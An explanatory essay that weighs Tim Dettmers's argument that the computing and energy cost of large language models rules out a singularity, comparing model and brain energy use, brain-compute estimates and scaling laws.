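# Whether the computing cost of large language models rules out a singularity and leaves them as aids to human work

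## The argument and its terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to carry out tasks by rewarding successful attempts. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers have made these models more capable largely by using more computation. Some researchers expect the models to take over improving AI and set off a runaway acceleration of technology, which many writers call a singularity. Others think the models use too much energy and computation per unit of useful thought for that to happen, and that their lasting value is in helping people work.

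*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) is the strongest recent statement of the sceptical view. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can do whatever people can do. Tim Dettmers is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that supports him, describes his research in *Tim Dettmers* as an effort to cut the resources that large models need. His speciality was quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer digits. *QLoRA*, by Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, cut the memory needed to adapt a model with 70 billion parameters from 840 gigabytes to 46. After years of this work, he thinks there is not much waste left to remove. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he recalled that he left efficiency research in August 2024 partly because its returns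 were diminishing. He moved to coding agents, programs in which a model writes and repairs software over many steps.

In the essay, Dettmers starts from the premise that computation is physical. A chip has to move numbers from memory to where it does arithmetic, and moving them farther takes more time and energy. He then states a general rule that linear progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. One of his examples is particle physics, where experiments now cost billions of dollars and have mostly ruled theories out. He applies the rule to AI and argues that chips have nearly stopped improving, that scaling had one or two years left as of December 2025, and that a machine trying to improve itself would meet the same limits. Instead of a singularity, he expects diffusion, in which ordinary firms and people put good-enough models to use and productivity rises gradually. He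 thinks an organisation aiming mainly at superintelligence will lose to those that spread useful tools.

### What a language model computes

Software cuts the text into tokens, the units that a model reads or writes, each about three quarters of an English word. It turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "bank" can reflect the word "river" six words earlier. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the stack again to get the next.

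A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that developers adjust when they build it, and the model uses them again for every token. Each weight takes about one multiplication and one addition per token. The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 billion FLOP for a token and 140 trillion for an answer of 1,000 tokens, or some 750 words. The software can store intermediate results for the earlier text instead of recomputing them, but each new token still has to go through the weights. Some designs reduce the computation by using only a fraction of the weights for any one token. Models that reason at length before they answer need more, since every token of reasoning takes as much computation as a token of the answer. Dettmers also stresses the work of fetching the weights from memory,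 which providers spread across many users by serving them at once.

All of that is inference, the computation spent each time someone uses the model. Training is the computation that produces the model in the first place. The software has the model predict the next token of an existing text, measures the error, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Working out the nudges takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction did, so the rule of thumb for training is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, against 2 for inference. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens then takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as generating 45 trillion tokens with the finished model. (The line blurs when developers train by trial and reward, because the model has to generate the attempts.)

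The developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over every later use, while inference adds a new cost with each task. A model can therefore be very expensive to train but cheap to use, so a claim that AI "costs too much" is unclear unless one knows whether it refers to training or inference.

### Three meanings of singularity

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Irving John Good (1966) described how a singularity could happen. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. Good's argument concerns only ability. It does not specify how much computation each successor would need or how long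 the design would take, which leaves open the objection that a singularity would require too much computation.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded", because minds greater than ours would be driving events and we could no more forecast the result than animals can forecast what we do. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also considered how it might never come. If brains compute far more than most people assumed, hardware might level off before a greater-than-human mind emerged. The world would then have very powerful machines and something like a golden age, but no runaway growth in intelligence. Dettmers describes a similar outcome.

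Unpredictability is a loose test, though. Henry Farrell, in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who wrote in 2010 that the Singularity had already happened and that we call it the industrial revolution. Technology grew exponentially, nobody could extrapolate it far ahead, and it disoriented everyone who lived through it. By Vinge's wording alone it is hard to say why that should not count. (Vinge himself would answer that superhuman intelligence is the essence of the thing.)

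Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, defined a singularity in measurable terms, as a point after which economic growth accelerates sharply as improvements in computing spread through the economy. In his model, whether that can happen depends on how easily information can replace labour, energy, materials and other inputs to production. If it replaces them poorly, cheaper computing eventually stops adding to growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, likewise suggested that growth may be constrained by whatever is essential but hard to improve. Nordhaus's tests indicated that no singularity was near, but his data predate LLMs in their present form.

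Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, distinguish growth whose rate rises without bound from growth so fast that output becomes infinite at a finite date. The second kind would occur if, for example, an economy started out growing at 2% a year and its growth rate doubled every time output doubled. The first doubling would take about 35 years, the next 17, the next under 9, and the whole infinite series about 70. Trammell and Korinek point out that infinite output is physically impossible, but growth could follow such a path for a while, until a shortage of land, energy or some other input stopped it.

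A shortage of computing power most directly affects Good's loop and the growth rate. The cost argument requires a definition of singularity that combines the two: a period in which machine-driven progress speeds itself up so much that growth leaves its historical range.

### General capability, augmentation and automation

General capability is competence across most of the intellectual tasks people do, including unfamiliar ones. A system would show it by, for example, drafting a lease and also finding the error in a spreadsheet unlike any in its training. A chess program doesn't have general capability, however well it plays, because it can do only one task.

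Dettmers sets a higher bar for true AGI, which he holds must also do physical work. He argues that robots will have limited impact because data from the physical world costs too much to collect, and he notes that stitching sleeves to a T-shirt is still an unsolved problem. This higher bar limits what the claim in his title proves. A system that couldn't stitch sleeves would fail his test, but it could still do everything that a chip designer or an AI researcher does at a desk, which is all that Good's loop requires to start.

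Augmentation means using AI to make a worker more productive while the worker still does or directs the task. Dettmers uses AI this way in his own writing. In a January 2026 post, he disclosed that a model had produced more than 95% of the text of his AGI essay. For the January post, he talked into a microphone for an hour, ran ten minutes of automated processing, and spent about two hours reviewing and editing. His old method would have taken days. Automation means using AI to complete a task in place of a worker, as when a system checks the order behind a customer's refund request, sends the money and closes the case without any employee reviewing it.

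The line between helping workers and replacing them is less clear than the definitions suggest. Dettmers, who worked in factory automation before AI, prefers to speak of degrees of automation. He says full automation almost never happens in practice, and a tool that takes a tenth off a ten-hour task still leaves nine hours of human work. But if ten people each save a tenth of their time and demand for what they make doesn't grow, nine of them can do all the work with the tool's help, and the other loses their job.

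### The premises and what follows from them

Set out in full, the argument from computing cost has five premises:

1. LLMs do mental work inefficiently.
2. Each improvement needs exponentially more resources.
3. Better chips, better algorithms and new supply will not cover the increase.
4. Model labour therefore stays expensive beside human labour.
5. A self-accelerating loop would stall for lack of computation.

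People draw two conclusions from them:

- **A.** No singularity will come from LLMs.
- **B.** The value of LLMs will lie mainly in augmentation.

Dettmers argues for premises 2, 3 and 5. He does not claim premise 1 in his essay, where he calls the transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, close to physically optimal. The best design for silicon may still compare badly with a brain, and he seems to think it does. In an undated forum comment, tim_dettmers wrote that the brain uses about 20 watts and packs in computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer we will ever be able to design. As for premise 4, he does not compare the price of a model's work with a wage in the essay.

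Steve Newman defended premise 5 earlier, in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, written when GPT-4 was current. He granted that AI systems might one day do all the work of AI researchers, but argued that they would still have to wait for chips to test their ideas, and that ideas would get harder to find. He compared self-improvement to a firm that spends $5 million on research to save $300,000 a year. The firm can reinvest the savings, but it needs more than sixteen years to recover the outlay, which is too slow for an explosion. Newman also thought that self-improvement would work best if AI systems were much cheaper than human researchers, so premise 4 supports A as well as B.

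Premises 1 and 4 are easy to confuse, but 1 could be true while 4 is false. A brain running on 20 watts uses 0.02 kilowatt-hours in an hour. If a model needs a hundred times as much energy to do the same hour's work, it uses 2 kilowatt-hours, which cost 20 cents at 10 cents each. An employer who pays a person $30 an hour for that work has little reason to care that the model is a hundred times less efficient. Chips usually cost a provider more than power does, so the true gap in cost is narrower than this. Even so, energy use alone doesn't determine which is cheaper, because a wage pays for much more than the energy a brain consumes.

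A also does not entail B. Dettmers himself gives the counterexample of China's fully automated "dark factories", where machines have replaced workers and no singularity has followed. The same could happen in offices. If models replaced a fifth of all workers over ten years, and all of those workers found equally productive jobs, the models would keep up the old output and the displaced workers would add a fifth to it. The economy would then produce about 20% more. This would be one of the largest upheavals in the history of work, but not a singularity, because it would add a little under 2 percentage points to annual growth for a decade and then stop.

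People disagree about how much automation is compatible with A. Nordhaus recounts that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a man can do, but expected productivity to keep rising without greatly accelerating. Nordhaus thinks Simon was wrong about productivity, and that machines able to duplicate people would probably make it accelerate a great deal. If so, A is hard to reconcile with complete automation, but it is still compatible with automating a large share of today's jobs.

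The inference also fails in the other direction. Vinge treated people working closely with computers as a separate route to the singularity, and probably an easier one than building a mind from scratch. On his view, language models could remain aids to human work and a singularity could still happen.

The absence of a singularity is therefore not enough to establish B. Premise 4 would establish it, if it holds for most tasks. So might a reason why people must stay in charge whatever the price, and Dettmers offers one, that computing power is finite and its owners will want to decide what it is used for. A has supporters who hardly rely on computing cost. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* Farrell discusses, would expect no runaway even if the cost argument failed, because they think the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside its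 technical design.

### The opposing claim

One claim on the other side is that scaling has already produced broad ability. Developers kept roughly the same training objective, added computation and data, and got systems that translate, write programs and work through mathematics without a separate design for each. People who hold this view see no reason for the range of abilities to stop growing now. Dettmers does not dispute this record, and he says he believes in scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used in training. His objection is about who can keep paying for more scaling.

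The other claim is that the cost of any fixed level of ability keeps falling. Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, and the company Together AI wrote the essay "Yes, AGI Will Happen" and debated Dettmers in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026). Fu responds to Dettmers's argument about physical limits by arguing that present systems leave a great deal of performance unused.

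Some of the better evidence for Fu's side comes from Dettmers. When he began working on coding agents, he used a small open model with 8 billion parameters that solved about 0% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test made of real software bugs. He raised its score to 24% by changing how the surrounding software handled the model's errors, such as slightly misspelled function names. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 25% at the time. In the AGI essay he also notes that the small Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai reached frontier performance without vast resources. He means this as a warning to companies that have spent fortunes on hardware, but it is equally evidence against premise 4.

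None of this refutes premise 2, which concerns the price of the next level of ability, while the falling-cost claim concerns levels already reached. If the best model cost ten times as much to train each year, and the price of matching last year's best fell to a tenth, money for progress at the frontier would soon run out, as Dettmers expects. Yet a task that cost $100 to hand to a model would cost $1 two years later. A could well be true then, even though machines would become cheaper than many human workers.

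## Energy and computation: language models compared with human brains

The first premise of the cost argument is that language models do mental work inefficiently. Inefficiency could refer to the power a model draws, the energy it uses to finish a task, the data it needs to learn, or the money the work costs. The strength of the premise depends on the measure, and people who argue over it often switch from one measure to another.

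Power is the comparison that most favors the brain, which uses 20 watts. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) gives 10.2 kilowatts as the maximum draw of a common server for language models, with eight Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 500 times the brain's power. But the server answers many people at once while a brain drafts one page, so the ratio means little without knowing how much work each does.

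### The energy of a short answer

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful figure. The researchers metered the machines behind Google's Gemini assistant and found that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). This includes the AI chips, the processors and memory around them, idle reserve machines and cooling, but not training, outside networks or the user's device. Counting only the busy AI chips would give 0.10 Wh. The median is a little odd, because the researchers ranked the models by average energy per prompt and took the average for the model that served the middle prompt. A few very heavy prompts would barely change it.

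Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query in a June 2025 blog post that Willison (2025) quotes. He didn't explain how he got the number, but outsiders can get close to it with simple arithmetic, as Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) does:

- Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes an answer of 500 tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the answer takes 10¹⁴ FLOP.
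- An H100 can do nearly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, but in practice achieves perhaps a tenth of that when it serves a model, largely because it waits on memory. The answer therefore takes about one second of one chip's time.
- With its share of the server and the cooling, the chip draws up to 1,500 watts, and on average about 70% of that. One second at 1,050 watts is 0.3 Wh.

Oviedo and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, simulated the same process using published speeds for open models and got a median of 0.31 Wh. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy used by AI tasks and found that the five for standard chat systems agree within a factor of 1.8. A widely quoted older figure of 3 Wh was based on an assumed answer of 2,000 tokens, far longer than a normal reply. The outside estimates support the low figures from Google and OpenAI, which have an obvious interest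 in reporting them.

### Reasoning and agents

The figures above are for short, plain answers. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a query with about 5,000 output tokens, which is common for reasoning models, uses 3.91 Wh. Bahi's central value for a reasoning answer is 4.7 Wh, with a range from 1.1 to 34, though nine of the ten underlying estimates come from one modelling study. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) uses a published estimate of 33.8 Wh for a long GPT-5 prompt with reasoning set high, which is near the top of Bahi's range.

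Some direct measurements are higher still. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports tests on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in which a model used 87 Wh per problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 50 Wh with reasoning switched off. The energy per token was almost the same, so the difference came from the model writing 75% more tokens with reasoning on. The machine used about 30 joules per token, roughly ten times what Oviedo and colleagues estimate for a busy commercial server. They found that figures from set-ups that don't process many requests together are 4 to 20 times too high, and a similar effect probably explains the gap.

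The energy used per token also rises as an output gets longer. In the tests in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), each of the last tokens in a long output took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as each of the first few thousand. Stored results from earlier text take up more and more memory, so the machine can handle fewer requests at once. In 8 of 44 comparisons, the same model used more energy and scored worse with reasoning on than with it off.

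Agents use a lot of computation. A coding agent calls the model again after every command it runs and every file it opens, and each time the model processes the whole history so far. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) counted the tokens in his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His median session made 24 calls, processed 592,439 tokens and used an estimated 41 Wh. He acknowledges that the estimate is rough. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' energy use, so he used Epoch AI's figure for a very long query and assumed that energy divides between kinds of token in the same way as Anthropic's prices.

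Zeke Hausfather of the payments company Stripe made a similar estimate in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026) and got much larger figures. Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 model calls and used 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates about 150 Wh per prompt (range 60 to 290) and about 600 Wh for a median session. About 96% of the tokens came from the agent reprocessing its own working history. The energy this reprocessing takes is the largest unknown in the estimate, and only the providers could resolve it.

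Bahi's figures of 150 Wh for a task delegated to an agent and 321 Wh for a coding session add no independent support, because the first is Hausfather's number and the second is the midpoint between his and Couch's. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports firmer figures, taken from a power meter. Agents running on a single local machine used a median of 17 Wh on the quickest family of engineering tasks and 98 Wh on the slowest. Failed runs mostly used more energy than successful ones, up to 2.9 times as much. Failures therefore add to the energy used per finished job. If half the runs fail and a failure uses twice the energy of a success, each finished job takes three times the energy of a successful run.

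### The same work done by a brain

Suppose a person takes 15 minutes to draft a page. At 20 watts, the brain uses 5 Wh in that time, about 15 times as much as a chatbot that produces a page in one short answer. If the model reasons at length first, it uses about as much energy as the brain. A long agent session uses far more, and its 600 Wh would run a brain for 30 hours.

| Piece of work | Energy | How long it would run a 20 W brain |
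|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini prompt (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds |
| Long reasoning query (Oviedo and colleagues) | 3.91 Wh | 12 minutes |
| Metered engineering run (*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*) | 17 to 98 Wh | 52 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| Median coding session (Couch) | 41 Wh | 2 hours |
| Median coding session (Hausfather) | 600 Wh | 30 hours |

Whether the agent is less efficient than a person depends on how long the person would have taken. If a 600 Wh session replaces a 40-hour week of work, the person's brain would have used 800 Wh, so the agent is slightly more efficient. If it replaces a four-hour afternoon, the brain would have used 80 Wh, and the agent uses more than seven times as much energy.

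The same uncertainty applies to bigger projects. *WFDB-x* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the core of a software package in seven programming languages over 15 days, generating 10 million output tokens. At Couch's rate of 1,950 Wh per million, the output alone took about 19.5 kilowatt-hours, and processing the agents' input would add to that. A brain could work for 975 hours on that much energy, or about 24 working weeks. One programmer could perhaps have written the package in that time, but nobody ran that comparison, and people had done the architectural design and some of the coding beforehand.

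Counting only the brain understates the energy a person uses. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on nearly 100 watts, and Hausfather puts his laptop at about 50 watts, more than twice what the brain uses. But this wider count can go too far. Melbourne Business School's *AI agents are scaling fast and so is their energy footprint* cites a 2024 study in which AI systems emitted up to 1,500 times less carbon per page than human writers. A ratio that large can't come from the brain alone. It requires counting something closer to the emissions from the writer's whole way of life, most of which would continue whether or not anyone wrote the page.

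### How much computing a brain does

Energy per page is the number of operations the work takes multiplied by the energy each operation uses. For a model, both are fairly easy to estimate. The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token counts only active parameters. Epoch AI assumes, for example, that GPT-4o has 400 billion parameters and uses a quarter of them for any one token. The rule also leaves out the work of relating each token to all the others, which is small for a short question but large for a long document. Epoch AI's estimate rises to 2.5 Wh for an input of 10,000 tokens and almost 40 Wh for 100,000.

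Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs. The most thorough attempt at an estimate is Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, compared four methods, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance. One method estimates the computation needed to imitate the brain's mechanism. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second in total. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain's equivalent is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a ten-thousandfold range.

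Measured in FLOP, a language model needs less computation than a brain to write a page, even at the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. A page of 500 words is about 670 tokens, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write it. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and takes 15 minutes to write the page uses 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, nearly 7,000 times as many. The ratio is about 70 at the bottom of Carlsmith's range and about 700,000 at the top.

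The brain uses far less energy per operation. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts, it uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each one. In Epoch AI's calculation, the data centre uses about 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, or 500 times more. (Across Carlsmith's range, the brain's advantage runs from 5 times to 50,000.) But the model needs about 7,000 times fewer operations to write a page, so it uses some 13 times less energy overall. Premise 1 is therefore true of energy per operation but false of the total energy used for short pieces of writing.

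This comparison is imperfect because a brain drafting a page is also seeing, hearing and keeping the body upright, and its page may be better. Writing may also not need much of what a brain can do. Chess does not, since a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can beat any person at it, and that is far fewer than the roughly one billion synapses in a honeybee's brain.

### Dettmers's estimate and Landauer's limit

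In a 2015 essay, long before his AGI essay, Dettmers argued that the brain's complexity made a singularity unlikely this century. He compared a single nerve cell to a small convolutional network, then the standard kind of neural network for recognising images. On this view a cell does much computing of its own before it fires, so counting only the signals between cells misses most of the brain's computation. He estimated the brain's total at about 10²¹ FLOP per second, a million times Carlsmith's figure, and compared it with the speed and slowing progress of supercomputers. In a forum comment he allowed for perhaps another hundredfold increase in capability before physical limits stopped progress.

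A physical limit on computation provides a check on Dettmers's figure of 10²¹ operations a second. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room or body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain doing 10²¹ operations a second on 20 watts would have 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for each operation, enough to erase about seven bits. Ordinary digital arithmetic that multiplies two 16-bit numbers and keeps only a 16-bit result erases more than that, so the brain can't literally be doing that much conventional arithmetic. Dettmers's figure makes sense only as the work a digital machine would need to do to imitate a brain's cells in detail.

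Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is harder to apply to brains than to chips. Carlsmith and the AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed how far it applies to brains in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*. At 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, present chips use more than three billion times the minimum for one bit. Even if every operation erased a thousand bits, they would still use more than three million times the minimum for those bits. Landauer's limit will therefore not stop chips from improving in the next few years.

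The gap between today's chips and Landauer's floor doesn't guarantee that chips will become more efficient. Chips spend most of their energy moving data and driving circuits hard enough to prevent errors, and that energy use could stop falling long before they get near the floor. Dettmers's recent argument is about moving data, so the gap doesn't refute it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies to the 2015 estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He writes that 10¹⁴ FLOP per second seems like more than enough for a human-level AI, assuming somebody knows the right algorithm and has spent a few years refining it. He gives 75% odds that a single high-end gaming computer of January 2023 could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed.

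He reaches his figure by lowering Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate. He assumes no more than 10¹⁴ signals a second, with 1 FLOP for each, then divides by a further factor of perhaps 100 because running an algorithm directly takes much less computation than simulating the cells that run it. He compares this to a laptop multiplying two numbers, which takes orders of magnitude longer if the laptop simulates every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the multiplication than if it uses its own processor. On this view, estimates like Dettmers's give the computation needed to simulate the brain's cells, which is much more than running its algorithms directly would take.

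Language models already draft contracts and fix software using a tiny fraction of 10²¹ FLOP per second, so useful mental work does not require copying nerve cells.

Byrnes's number is much less certain. He says he offers no justification for the factor of 100, and the estimate assumes an algorithm that nobody had. He is also quite confident that an AI of von Neumann's ability needs important new ideas, so his argument gives little support to the claim that today's language models will reach that level. It does weaken the inference that the necessary hardware is out of reach because the brain is complicated.

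### Learning

Premise 1 is plainly true of data. A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words, or 290 million tokens, by the age of 20. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens has processed about 50,000 times as much, which would take a person about a million years at the same rate. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of brain and AI researchers, makes the same contrast between infants, who learn language from limited data, and models, which need vast collections of text.

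The ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference. Children also learn from sight, touch and other people, and they start with a brain shaped by evolution. The model ends up with some knowledge of law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, a range no 20-year-old has. Fellous and colleagues point out a second weakness: a language model's weights don't change while people use it, whereas a person consolidates new memories every day. More text doesn't fix this. An employee who learns a firm's filing system still knows it a month later, but an agent has to read about it again, which is part of why Hausfather's logs contain so much rereading. Poor data efficiency should hurt most where few written records exist, as with a new laboratory technique or a firm's unwritten habits.

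Training also takes a lot of energy. Epoch AI reports that training models comparable to GPT-4o drew 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, or roughly 50 gigawatt-hours. *How much energy does AI actually consume?* (Clark, 2025) gives a similar figure for GPT-4, apparently taken from another source.

Sam Altman argues that training a human also takes energy, counting 20 years of life, all the food eaten in that time, and the evolution of the 100 billion people who came before. He thinks the fair comparison is between the energy a trained model uses to answer a question and the energy a person uses to answer it. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman would like to remind you that humans use a lot* reported his remarks in February 2026.

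Twenty years of food at 2,000 kilocalories a day contains about 17 megawatt-hours, so one training run uses as much energy as feeding some 3,000 people to adulthood. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, notes that companies use many times as much computation on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run. Altman's appeal to evolution doesn't help his argument much, because the energy used by earlier generations would also count towards a model that learned from the text they wrote.

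A deeper objection is that people do not raise children to get questions answered. People eat whether or not they have a job, so replacing a writer with a model does not reduce how much food is eaten, while training the model uses additional electricity.

Altman's argument about sharing is stronger. Once a developer has trained a model, it can copy the weights onto as many servers as it can afford, and every copy has the full benefit of the training, whereas each person has to be educated from birth. ChatGPT had 300 million users when Epoch AI wrote, and 50 gigawatt-hours of training energy divided among them is about 170 Wh each, roughly the energy used by one of Hausfather's prompts. Divided instead among a billion messages a day for nine months, the training adds a little under 0.2 Wh to each message. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh for a message to a free chatbot, which includes a share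 of development, is similar in scale. Each message's share of the training energy is larger if few people use the model or its developer replaces it after a few months.

### The electricity bill and the wage

A server with eight H100 chips that draws 10 kilowatts uses 10 kilowatt-hours in an hour. At 16.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the US household price that Bahi uses, that electricity costs $1.68. On Epoch AI's assumptions, the server could generate about 28,800 short answers in that hour. A person who takes 15 minutes to write a page would write four pages in the same time and, at $30 an hour, would cost an employer about 18 times as much as the server's electricity.

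An hour's work costs $30, which would buy about 179 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A model would therefore have to use about 9,000 times as much energy as a brain for the same work before its electricity cost as much as the worker. On an average day, Hausfather's agents used 3 kilowatt-hours, 19 times what his brain would use in eight hours. That electricity cost 50 cents.

Electricity is only a small part of what a model costs. Couch's typical day used 1,300 Wh, worth about 22 cents, while the tokens cost $15 to $20 at Anthropic's prices. Epoch AI put the rent of one H100 at about $2 an hour, so eight would cost $16, nearly ten times the cost of the power they use. Sherwood News' *Here's how much power and water ChatGPT might be using per month* quotes Altman's prediction that the cost of intelligence will eventually fall to near the cost of electricity as the production of data centres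 becomes automatic. On Couch's figures, the price of tokens would have to fall by a factor of about 80 to match the cost of electricity.

Even if each task uses little electricity, there may not be enough power for everyone's tasks. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each gave agents ten tasks and asked a chatbot twenty short questions a day, the computing would draw about 63 gigawatts on average, nearly as much as all the world's data centres in 2026.

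## How much more computation each improvement needs

Today's models use little electricity for most tasks, but building better ones could still cost too much. Premise 2 is that each improvement needs exponentially more resources. If so, a developer must keep multiplying its spending to make steady progress. Much of the evidence comes from scaling laws, which developers use to predict how good a model will be before training it.

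### The scaling law

The original scaling laws predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss is the average, over all the tokens in a test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A model with a loss of 3 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 5%, and one with a loss of 2 about 14%.

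In its simplest form the law is:

L = K × C^(−κ)

L is the loss and C is the training computation in FLOP. K is a constant that depends on the model's design and the text. The exponent κ (kappa) is a small positive number that sets how quickly the loss falls as computation grows. Researchers find K and κ by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results.

If κ is 0.05, doubling the computation multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a cut of 3.4%. Halving the loss requires multiplying the computation by 2^(1/0.05), which is 2²⁰, or about a million.

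| Cut in loss | Computation needed, if κ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 times as much |
| 10% | 8 times |
| 50% | 1 million times |
| 75% | 1 trillion times |

The value of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the law in 2020. According to *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), they found that the law held across several orders of magnitude and advised developers to increase model size faster than the amount of text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, often called the Chinchilla paper, which found that parameters and training text should grow at the same pace. Because training computation grows with the product of the two, a developer with 100 times the computation should use ten times the parameters and ten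 times the text.

Later versions of the law add a floor:

L = E + K × C^(−κ)

E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of computation removes, because text is partly unpredictable. No model can reliably predict how a stranger will finish the sentence "My sister's name is". Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, derives this form from a law with separate terms for model size and data. If the loss falls with model size at exponent α and with data at exponent β, and the developer splits computation optimally between them, then κ = αβ/(α + β).

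In this version κ describes only the excess above the floor, so its value isn't directly comparable with Kaplan's 0.05. Lu uses 0.063 for illustration. Suppose the floor is 1.5 and a model's loss is 2.0. At that value of κ, halving the excess, which brings the loss to 1.75, takes about 60,000 times the computation. If α and β were both 0.3, κ would be 0.15, and the same step would take about 100 times the computation. Small differences in the exponent therefore greatly change the computation needed, but with any of these values the developer has to keep multiplying the computation to keep lowering the loss.

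Until about 2024, scaling mostly meant more pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Since then, developers have put much of their additional computation into training with rewards and into longer reasoning when people use the model, neither of which the formulas above describe.

### Ord's case that the returns are poor

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that people have mistaken poor returns for good news. The graphs in the Kaplan paper have logarithmic axes, which the plotting software cropped so that the line runs from one corner to the other. This makes any power law look like steady progress. On the graph for computation, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while the computation rises a millionfold. If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, the computation required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists usually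 count a problem as tractable when the computation it needs grows as a fixed power of its size, but the powers they have in mind are rarely higher than 3.

Ord acknowledges that growth as a 20th power isn't strictly exponential. He adds that the curve in the Chinchilla paper bends so that each gain takes even more computation than a power law would predict. A floor on the loss would produce such a bend. Under a power law, Premise 2 is exactly right if an improvement means halving the loss, because each halving multiplies the computation by the same factor.

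Ord allows that scaling may still have made sense for the companies. When the first scaling laws appeared, the largest experiments cost a tiny fraction of what a big company could afford, so companies could increase the cost thousands of times over. The result might be a system able to replace more than half of human labour. Progress could then be impressive each year even if it was poor for the money spent. Ord also allows that each generation of models might earn enough to pay for the next, until developers run short of power, chips or data, or until the models can improve themselves.

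### How a logarithmic axis hides the cost

OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 with two charts of its scores on the AIME mathematics competition. One plotted the score against computation spent on training, the other against computation spent on answering. In both, the score rose in a nearly straight line, but the horizontal axis was logarithmic. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord calls this a log-x chart and warns that it makes the results look better than they are. A straight line on such a chart means that computation must grow exponentially for the score to rise steadily, whereas on the usual chart of Moore's law, where the vertical axis is logarithmic, it means exponential progress.

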